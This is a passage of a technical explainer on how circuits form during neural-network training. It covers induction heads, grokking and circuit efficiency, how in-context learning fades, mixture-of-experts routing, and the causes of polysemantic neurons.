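Singh and colleagues also trained the network repeatedly from the same initial weights, with only one second-layer head active, a different one each time. Every head learned the task, but more slowly than the full network. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but weren't needed for the final accuracy.

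The head that formed fastest when trained alone was also the first to form and the strongest in the full network, as one would expect from a race between pathways. The rest of the order didn't match. The head that formed second in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone. One possible reason is that heads can help each other form as well as compete. For example, a useful output from one head might strengthen the training signal for the first-layer records that another head also needs.

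### Simpler solutions on the way

A network whose loss has plateaued may still have learned part of the task. Before the circuit formed, Singh and colleagues' network was right about 50% of the time, while guessing among all five labels would give 20%. It had learned to choose one of the two labels in the context, but not which image each label belonged to. First-layer heads also contributed directly to the output at this stage. By the end of training, removing that direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

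*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) identified such intermediate solutions using data from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a new random chain, usually with two or three symbols, so the transformer had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

For a long sequence, a nearly optimal estimate of the probability that symbol *j* follows symbol *i* is

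(*c*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*N*ᵢ + *k*)

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *j* has followed *i*, *N*ᵢ is the number of times anything has followed *i*, and *k* is the number of symbols. In the sequence A B A B A B A B A, B has followed A four times out of four. The estimate for B is therefore 5/6, or 83%. A simpler method uses only how often each symbol occurs and ignores the order. It gives B 4/9, or 44%, and so predicts the wrong symbol.

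The two-layer transformers went through three stages. At first they gave every symbol about the same probability. Next they used the overall frequencies in the sequence, and the loss barely improved for a long time. Then the loss fell quickly as they began to use the previous symbol. By then the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second layer attended to all the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. A one-layer transformer never reached the third stage.

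To explain the order, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two sets of weights. One determines how far back the first layer attends, and the other which symbols the second layer matches. When the weights start out uniform, the first gradient step begins to strengthen matches between identical symbols, but it shifts the first layer's attention mostly towards the current position, which is of no use for the final circuit. The gradient clearly shifts attention towards the previous position only at the second step, when matching has begun to form.

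If the first layer attends mainly to the current position while matching is still almost uniform, the model just counts every symbol, so the partly formed circuit computes the frequency solution. The analysis also predicted an odd side effect, in which the first layer starts to give more weight to positions three or five back as well as one back. Edelman and colleagues saw this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss. The evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear in real transformers than in the simplified model.

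To test whether the frequency solution helps or hinders the final one, they also trained transformers on chains in which the frequencies gave no useful information. For example, if a two-symbol chain switches with the same probability from either symbol, both symbols are equally common in the long run. These transformers learned much faster and hardly paused on the plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This suggests that the frequency solution delays the circuit's formation, although other theoretical work has found cases in which partial solutions speed up learning.

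When the next symbol depended on the previous two, transformers with three heads per layer went through four stages, while those with one head per layer did no better than using the last symbol alone. All these experiments used sequences far simpler than language. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also notes that the work assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show what happens when a network sees the same chains repeatedly and could memorise them.

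### Data that favour the circuit

An induction circuit is useful only if the context contains information that the weights don't. Text often contains such information because many words are bursty, meaning they occur in clusters. Suppose a word accounts for 1 in 100,000 words overall, but 10 of the 2,000 words in an article about it. Predicting the word from its overall frequency gives a loss of 11.5 each time it occurs, while predicting it from its frequency in the article gives 5.3.

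*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports that, in experiments that varied the training data, in-context learning emerged when items appeared in bursts and when the data contained many rare classes. It was stronger when an item's meaning changed between contexts. A later summary in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) adds variation within each class to these properties. Without these properties, in-context learning takes much more training to appear or doesn't appear at all.

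Rare classes probably help for the same reason that a shared pathway can win the neural race. Training can strengthen a match-and-copy circuit on every repeated pair, but it strengthens a connection that stores one class's label only when that class occurs. In the 2022 experiments, models initially either learned from the context or stored labels in their weights, but not both. Models could do both when the data had a few very common classes and many rare ones, like the words in a language.

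This need not conflict with the finding that more classes delayed the induction circuit in Singh and colleagues' task. Random labels made memorisation impossible in that task, so more classes made matching harder without giving the circuit an advantage over a competitor. In-context learning also sometimes fades with further training, and the data can affect whether it lasts.

### A larger circuit in OLMo 2

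Language models can also learn from a few labelled examples in a prompt. If the prompt labels pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", a model can label a new sentence even though the labels have no meaning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied this ability in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

The circuit resembles induction, but it matches sentences by class instead of matching tokens. Heads in the middle layers add each sentence's class to the residual stream at its label. Later heads match the new sentence's class to these stored classes and copy the corresponding label. Another set of heads detects whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the later heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt, and the model tends not to output a label.

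To see when these abilities develop, Gao and Gao tested six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and five of the 7-billion-parameter model. Each prompt had four labelled sentences, with either two labels used twice each or four different labels. They tested 30 prompts of each kind at every checkpoint and found that the abilities developed in the following order.

1. Copying a repeated label was present at the earliest checkpoints, after 21 billion tokens in the smaller model and 42 billion in the larger one.
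2. Withholding a label appeared in the smaller model between 315 and 839 billion tokens. The share of prompts with four different labels on which it still produced one fell from 60% to 13%. In the larger model this share was already 17% at the first checkpoint.
3. Retrieval by class appeared in the larger model by 630 billion tokens, when it preferred the correct label to the alternative in 67% of the prompts with four different labels. The smaller model never learned to do this.

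The first checkpoints come long after the period of training when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, so they can't show when copying began. Neither model shows all three steps appearing in turn, so the order combines the late appearance of withholding in one model with the late appearance of retrieval in the other. Gao and Gao also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but it performed at chance at every checkpoint.

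Gao and Gao argue that the parts depend on one another in this order because a model can't withhold a copy before it can make one, and can't match by class before the class records exist. This argument doesn't explain why withholding should come before retrieval. When they trained four-layer transformers from scratch on a similar task, retrieval formed without any withholding mechanism in all six runs, across two kinds of data. They then made the correct label unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned this version, and a mechanism sensitive to repetition formed in all four.

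## What happens when two circuits can do the same job?

The clamping experiments used a task that memorisation couldn't solve, but many tasks allow more than one solution. A network can memorise its training examples or learn a rule that also covers new ones, and either approach gives the right answers on the training set. The network can switch from one to the other long after it has stopped making mistakes in training.

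### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported on small transformers that got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Much later in training, the models' accuracy on new examples rose sharply. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer with 4 attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using all the training pairs at every step, and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

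The task is small and supervised. The network trains 40,000 times on the same 3,800 or so pairs, each labeled with its correct sum. A language model in self-supervised training, by contrast, trains on most of its text about once.

### Addition by rotation

The trained network adds numbers by converting them into rotations. In the simplest version, the number *n* corresponds to *n*/113 of a full turn, so 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. These angles add up to 477.9°, which points in the same direction as 117.9°, the angle for 37.

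The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. It also uses several frequencies, where frequency *k* means that the number 1 corresponds to *k*/113 of a turn, or *w* = 2π*k*/113 in radians. The embedding turns *a* and *b* into their sines and cosines, and the attention and MLP layers combine these using the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and a similar one for the sine. The output weights then give each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.

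A single frequency doesn't clearly separate the correct answer from the others. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 with *k* = 14 but −0.990 with *k* = 35. Nanda and colleagues' main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and when the five scores are added, the correct answer's total is clearly higher than any other's.

Ablations support this description. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency closely matched the activity, and replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

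Other networks solve the same task differently. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), later work named this method the "clock" algorithm, found an alternative called "pizza", and showed that one network can contain several algorithms in parallel.

### Three phases behind one jump

Once they knew the final circuit, Nanda and colleagues looked for it earlier in training using two progress measures. Restricted loss is computed with only the five key frequencies left in the logits, so it falls as the rotation circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is computed on only the training pairs, with those frequencies removed. It rises as the network's answers on those pairs come to depend on the rotation circuit.

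| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The rotation circuit thus forms gradually over 8,000 steps, while the training and test losses change little. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorising circuit produces noise on new pairs that interferes with the general circuit, so test performance jumps only when the general circuit becomes strong enough to compete.

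Weight decay appears to drive both later phases. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell faster during clean-up. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or some other regularisation it didn't occur in these networks. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together, with no delay between them.

Researchers need the finished circuit to define the progress measures, and Nanda and colleagues couldn't use them to predict when the test loss would drop. A delayed jump in accuracy also doesn't prove that the expected circuit has formed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied questions that require combining two facts through a linking entity. In one experiment the training curve looked like grokking, but the middle layers didn't correctly recover the linking entity, and the network was worse at transferring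 its ability than networks that had formed the expected circuit.

### Why the general circuit can win

The memorising circuit already gives the right answers on the training data, so it isn't obvious why further training should replace it. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that the general circuit replaces the memorising one because it is more efficient, meaning it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

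Even when every training answer is correct, larger logits lower the loss by making the answers more confident. Weight decay counteracts this by penalizing large weights. Training can reduce both the loss and the weight penalty by shifting strength from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one. For grokking to occur, the general circuit must also form more slowly, or it would dominate from the start. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths were adjustable. The delay disappeared when both tables gained strength equally fast, and test loss never fell when the general table was the less efficient one.

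The less efficient circuit doesn't always disappear. Suppose the general circuit needs a norm of 1 to produce a logit of 1, the memorising circuit needs a norm of 2, and the two together must produce a logit of 10. If logits are proportional to the norm, the total squared norm is lowest when the general circuit produces 8 and the memorising circuit produces 2. That total is 8² + 4² = 80, compared with 100 for the general circuit alone. But if logits grow with the cube of the norm, as when every weight in a three-layer ReLU network grows by the same factor, the general circuit alone has a squared norm of 4.6, compared with a total of 10.3 for the same split. Depth again favours a single circuit, as it did for parallel linear pathways.

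### Predictions about dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new training example, whereas a general circuit can already handle new examples. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorisation would become less efficient as the dataset grew, but generalisation would not. At some critical dataset size, the two should be equally efficient.

They tested this on one-layer transformers, again with addition modulo 113. To get networks that could only memorise, they trained on random answers. To get networks that relied on the general circuit, they trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric part accounted for over 95% of the logits' size. As predicted, the norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed level in the networks that relied on the general circuit, although both varied considerably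 with the random initialisation.

The theory also predicts that grokking can go backwards. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the pairs until it had generalised, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed from near 100% to near zero, which they call ungrokking. The network had already trained on every example in the subset, so new material can't have caused the collapse. The theory also correctly predicted that the threshold would be the same for different strengths of weight decay, since changing the strength doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. They also found ungrokking on other tasks.

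Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least 6 ended with middling test accuracy, such as 83%. This "semi-grokking" is weaker evidence, because the theory allows it but doesn't require it, and Varma and colleagues suspected that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

### Rival explanations of grokking

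The main weakness of the efficiency account is its reliance on weight decay. Other researchers have observed grokking without it, although grokking is then slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may favour small norms. But they can't explain why the general circuit forms more slowly.

Some researchers attribute grokking to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss late in training. Most of Varma and colleagues' networks grokked without them, so slingshots can't be the whole explanation. Another proposal is that large initial weights let the network memorise quickly, and regularisation then takes a long time to shrink the weights enough for the network to generalise. This is compatible with the efficiency account, because large initial weights could be one reason the general circuit is slow to appear.

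Another explanation is that the network's features barely change at first and only later adapt to the task. The network initially fits the training set by adjusting how it combines its random initial features. These suit the task poorly, so it does badly on new examples. Test accuracy rises once the features change. This account doesn't need weight decay, and it fits the neural-race experiments, in which networks with large initial weights learned the training pairings but failed on the others. However, it doesn't obviously predict that a network will revert to memorising below a critical dataset size, which is the efficiency account's most distinctive success. Both processes could contribute.

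### In-context learning can fade

In sequence models, a competing circuit can also displace a general one after it has formed. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each example contained eight labelled images and a final image to label, and three of the eight came from the same class as the final one. Each class kept its label throughout training. The model could therefore copy the label from the context or store the labels of all 1,600 classes in its weights.

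One test randomly replaced the labels with 0 and 1, so stored labels were useless and the model had to use the context. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell. Another test left the right class out of the context, so only stored labels could help, and accuracy slowly increased. The training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because its training runs stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked. Most of the new runs continued for 50 million steps.

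This is roughly the opposite of grokking, since stored answers replace a more general method. Singh and colleagues suggest this happens because attention is never perfectly concentrated on the matching item (it was 97% in the earlier example), so copying from the context leaves a small error that stored answers can avoid.

In-context learning declined more gradually when there were more classes, or when a few classes were common and many were rare, although an extreme imbalance prevented it altogether. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. Wider models kept the ability longer, which suggests that the two methods compete for space in the residual stream.

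The most reliable remedy was a penalty on the squared weights, which has much the same effect as weight decay. With a penalty of suitable strength, in-context learning didn't decline during the runs, but the models memorized few labels. Varma and colleagues think circuit efficiency explains this too, because copying from the context is a general method that needs a smaller weight norm.

### Rivals that share parts

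Competition explains why in-context learning fades, but not why it appears. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied this question in two-layer transformers without MLP neurons. The data had 12,800 image classes with fixed labels. In each example, the model saw two labelled images and had to label a third, which belonged to the same class as one of the first two.

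The method that eventually dominated was a hybrid, in which the model recalls which of the two labels in the context belongs to the final image's class. The right label has to be in the context, but it doesn't have to be next to the right image. To see which method the model was relying on, the researchers swapped the two labels. If the model had always seen class X with label 24 and class Y with 25, the test paired X with 25 and Y with 24. A model that copies from the context then answers 25 for X, and one that uses the hybrid method answers 24. Both methods were present between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, while the model gradually shifted from copying to the hybrid method.

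The second layer hardly changed during this transition. Replacing the second-layer weights in earlier checkpoints with those from the end of training barely changed the models' behaviour, except at the very start of training. The change was in the first layer, where the heads switched from attending to the previous token, which an induction circuit requires, to attending to their own position. Freezing the first layer at any point also froze the model's behaviour.

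These shared parts help in-context learning to form. When the researchers trained a model on random labels, so that only in-context learning could work, it struggled. It learned quickly when they gave it the finished second layer from a model that had ended with the hybrid method. In-context learning earlier in that model's training might have made the layer useful, so they repeated the test with second layers from a model trained on data that allowed only the hybrid method. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million examples into training still worked. Earlier ones had not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

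In ordinary training too, the hybrid method helps in-context learning form only for a limited time. If the hybrid method had fully formed before the model received data that allowed both methods, in-context learning never appeared. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

### Keeping in-context learning alive

Their mathematical model of the race has a loss of the form

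(*E*₁ + μ) × *E*₂ + α*K*

where *E*₁ is the error of in-context learning, *E*₂ is the error of the hybrid method, and *K* is a penalty that disappears only if one of the two gives up its own first-layer part. Each error depends on a product of three factors, as in the induction experiments, and the two methods share two of these factors. In-context learning is faster because its own factor has 20 numbers to learn, compared with 160 for the hybrid.

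If μ is above zero, perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of μ*E*₂, so training eventually moves to the hybrid. If μ is zero, the faster method stays dominant permanently. In this model, making in-context learning as accurate as its rival could therefore preserve it.

In the original data, the matching image in the context was usually a different drawing of the same character, which made matching harder. When the researchers replaced it with an exact copy of the final image, in-context learning persisted, even though the stored labels were just as easy to use as before. In a 12-layer model with MLP neurons, in-context learning showed no sign of declining with exact copies, while with ordinary data it had started to fade.

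### Does this happen in language-model pretraining?

None of these experiments used a large language model. Singh and colleagues note that language has many rare words, which delays the fading, and that weight decay may help prevent it. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining, where the dataset size, weight decay and number of passes through the data all differ. They do cite two related results. In a masked language model, attention to syntax emerged before accuracy on a grammar test improved, and in another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was on a plateau.

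Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small network, called a router, that sends each token to a few of them. The experts chosen across the layers form each text's route through the model, which researchers can track from checkpoint to checkpoint.

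Li and colleagues used ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE and counted a training text as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed low. This is a loose use of the word, because OLMoE saw most texts only once and could reach a low loss on a text before seeing it. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. Groups of texts reached a low loss at different times, and accuracy on related test questions rose later. The delay was longer for texts that took longer to learn. They call this "local grokking".

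They then compared the routes of different texts by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one route into another. For example, the routes 3-9-4 and 3-7-4 are one substitution apart. At first, nearly all texts took similar routes. The routes diverged as the model learned individual texts, then became more alike again after the loss on those texts levelled off. The routes converged most in the early layers, but grew further apart in the final layer.

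The correlation between route distance and test accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four subjects, while training loss had no consistent relation to test accuracy. Successive layers' choices also became smoother, according to a second measure. However, the published formula for that measure gives higher values to more erratic routes, so its positive correlation with accuracy is hard to interpret.

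These correlations come from at most ten checkpoints of one model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. Li and colleagues also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which builds a jump into each group's accuracy curve. They didn't test whether changing the routes affected generalisation. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) criticises work on grokking in mixture-of-experts models for testing models only after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning might cause part of the effect. It instead looks for delayed generalisation during pretraining, using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

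Texts can come to take more similar routes without coming to share a circuit. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) shows that, because routers are linear, similar hidden states are enough to explain similar choices of expert. The convergence could therefore be a by-product of changes in the residual stream. *Output Dilution* (2026) tested how well each expert's output revealed moral content at 11 OLMoE checkpoints. Average accuracy was 92–94% from the first checkpoint, and no stable group of experts came to reveal moral content better than the rest. This result concerns what the experts represent rather than which ones the router selects, so it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, but it gives no sign of specialised experts emerging during training.

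Much of the competition between routes may also end before the period Li and colleagues studied. *Ban&Pick* (2025) cites a finding from OLMoE's developers that about 60% of routing decisions had settled after 1% of pretraining. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that routing becomes rigid early, and more so when the training data repeats.

The router doesn't always select the best available route. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the chosen routes in OLMoE and three other models with alternatives that used the same amount of computation. For tokens that the models predicted confidently, the router's preferences matched the quality of the routes. For difficult tokens in reasoning problems, the router didn't select some available routes that had a lower loss. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure, which calculates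 the prediction loss only for the route the model takes and so doesn't measure whether an unused route would be better.

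## Why does one neuron come to respond to several things?

Two features can share a neuron. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make a network harder to study, because we can't tell from high activity in a neuron which of its features is present.

There are three main explanations. In superposition, features share a neuron because there are too few neurons. In incidental sharing, they share one by chance because of the random starting weights. In recursive generalisation, a neuron first learns one pattern and then comes to respond to related ones too.

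### Superposition in a toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features and then restore it. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list *x* by a matrix *W* to get a shorter list, and then tries to recover the original:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *b* is a list of learned offsets. The loss is the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

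With five features and two hidden dimensions, the features the network stored depended on their sparsity, or how often each was zero. When the features were never zero, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

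A simplified case shows why sparsity matters. The five features are equally important, and each is either on (1) or off (0). Their vectors have length 1.20 and are spaced 72° apart, and every offset is −0.45. If only one feature is on, its own output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its two neighbours get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two get negative sums, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the network restores the list perfectly.

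The network makes errors when several features are on together. If two features that aren't neighbours are on, their vectors largely cancel, and the network outputs 0 for both and 0.45 for the feature between them, which is off. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which a network might read "dog" and "heart" together as "apple".

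The table gives the average total squared error, calculated for features that turn on independently.

| Arrangement | Each feature on 5% of the time | Each feature on 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two features stored separately, three ignored | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Five features in a pentagon | 0.03 | 1.51 |

Two or more features are on together in only 2% of inputs in the case with rare features, but in 81% in the case with common ones. The pentagon is therefore much better for rare features and much worse for common ones. It also depends on the ReLU, which removes small overlaps. Without the ReLU, the networks learned only the most important features, much as principal component analysis would.

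The two hidden dimensions in this model are not really neurons, because rotating them changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU in the hidden layer, where the individual units matter. As the features became sparser, its neurons went from responding to one feature each to several.

Larger models also show superposition, at least among their token vectors. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. These models give each of tens of thousands of tokens a vector in a space of only a few thousand dimensions. The overlaps between the vectors were inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as the toy model predicts. This result is about directions in a shared space, and it doesn't show that single MLP neurons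 respond to unrelated things.

### Sharing by accident

A neuron can come to respond to several features even when there is no shortage of neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023). They used a similar toy network, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features, only one feature on in each input, and a penalty on the total activity of the hidden neurons.

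At the start of training, every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Each weight grows in proportion to its size, because larger weights contribute more to restoring the feature. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Suppose a feature's weights to two neurons are 0.3 and 0.2, growth adds 10% per step, and the penalty subtracts 0.025. After one step the weights are 0.305 and 0.195. The gap keeps widening until one neuron represents the feature alone.

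Two features can end up at the same neuron in this way. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting out strongest at the same neuron, so on average about five pairs do. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature also triggers the output for the other, and training separates them. If the signs are opposite, the neuron is positive for one feature and negative for the other. The final ReLU then removes the interference, so sharing the neuron doesn't increase the loss and training keeps the arrangement.

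About half the pairs have opposite signs, so two or three neurons stay polysemantic while some 900 are unused. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the expected number of shared ones. Lecomte and colleagues ran simulations that roughly matched this estimate, and found that some kinds of noise in the hidden neurons can replace the penalty. They presented incidental sharing as an addition to superposition, since a network can have both.

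### Recursive generalisation

Under both of these explanations, the features that share a neuron can be unrelated. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they usually have something in common. He published the essay on 15 October 2026 and calls it a "working hypothesis". Cammarata is a researcher at the AI company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which presented the cat-and-car neuron as an example of a polysemantic neuron.

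His alternative is that a neuron grows "offshoots the way a tree branch sprouts sub-branches". One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, but someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated.

Cammarata also re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they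 share the V shape.

*Zoom In* illustrated superposition with a separate circuit, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. The idea was that later neurons could recover the car from that combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layers to an architecture that trained deep layers badly and to weak tools for studying the neurons. He reports that with later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions of this model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller models, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons responded to particular kinds. Superposition would predict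 more mixing of unrelated things in the smaller models.

This comparison counts more against superposition than the V shape does, because the V shape is an after-the-fact interpretation of one neuron. However, the comparison comes from image classifiers trained on labels, and it relies on the same judgement of what is easy to interpret.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity as separate "poles". He reports that about 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and he had not yet understood the remaining 2–4%.

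### What counts as one meaning?

These percentages depend on what counts as a single meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines this too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. With enough effort, one can find something in common between almost any two things, so a loose standard could make a neuron that responds to an arbitrary mixture of things look as if it generalises.

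Some apparent mixtures turn out to have a precise explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. The decoded addresses also contained "pr" words. Shared properties aren't always this easy to check. One neuron in the essay responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to sea voyages and steam engines, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is one meaning.

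Cammarata notes in a footnote that the share of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on the threshold for weak activations and on "what you view as 'one thing'". He doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he kept it because early readers wanted one. He thinks the important question is why the responses share a neuron.

Mowshowitz also points out that the apparent rise in interpretable neurons from 1.7% to 90% compares different models. The lower figure comes from an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, which in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The 1.7% and 70% figures are for the same model, but they come from different methods.

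Other critics doubt how much follows even if the claim is right. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that explaining neurons one by one can't guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron may do something different in combination with others. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

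There is already evidence that combinations of neurons can matter. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors in the early layers that were not apparent from single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. But the split doesn't explain how those features came to share a neuron, because a sparse autoencoder might separate cats from cars whether the network had packed them together arbitrarily or had learned a V shape.

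### The companion paper

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits that produce and use them, and called each group a mode. This mostly avoided the question of what counts as one concept. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others for the model's output. The paper also describes some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic".

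Many of the stray responses are weak activations, which mattered little on average. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. However, the effect on a few inputs could still be large.

They then tested whether short written descriptions could predict what neurons do. Given a description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where it fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a lenient test, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. Simulating the activity token by token is harder. When they replaced a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones, they reversed 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that such a replacement could reverse.

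These results make neurons a more useful unit of study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) likewise found that circuits traced through neurons can do as well as those traced through sparse autoencoders. But these findings don't fully answer Nanda's objection, because a short description can list two unrelated things and still predict the neuron's activity well.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. If a neuron really stood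 for two unrelated features, one would expect this more often, because the neuron adds to the residual stream along the same direction whichever feature activates it.

### Telling the explanations apart during training

Apart from Cammarata's account of how the "iy" neuron grew, this evidence about language models comes from finished networks, which can't show how the responses came together. The three explanations predict different histories for a polysemantic neuron:

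| | Superposition | Incidental sharing | Recursive generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the responses | Usually none, and they rarely occur together | None | Each resembles an earlier one |
| Order of appearance | No fixed order | The starting weights favour both | One first, then its offshoots |
| Training again from new random weights | Pairings can change | Pairings change | Similar kinds of offshoot |
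| Training with fewer neurons | More unrelated pairings | More accidental pairings | Broader concepts |

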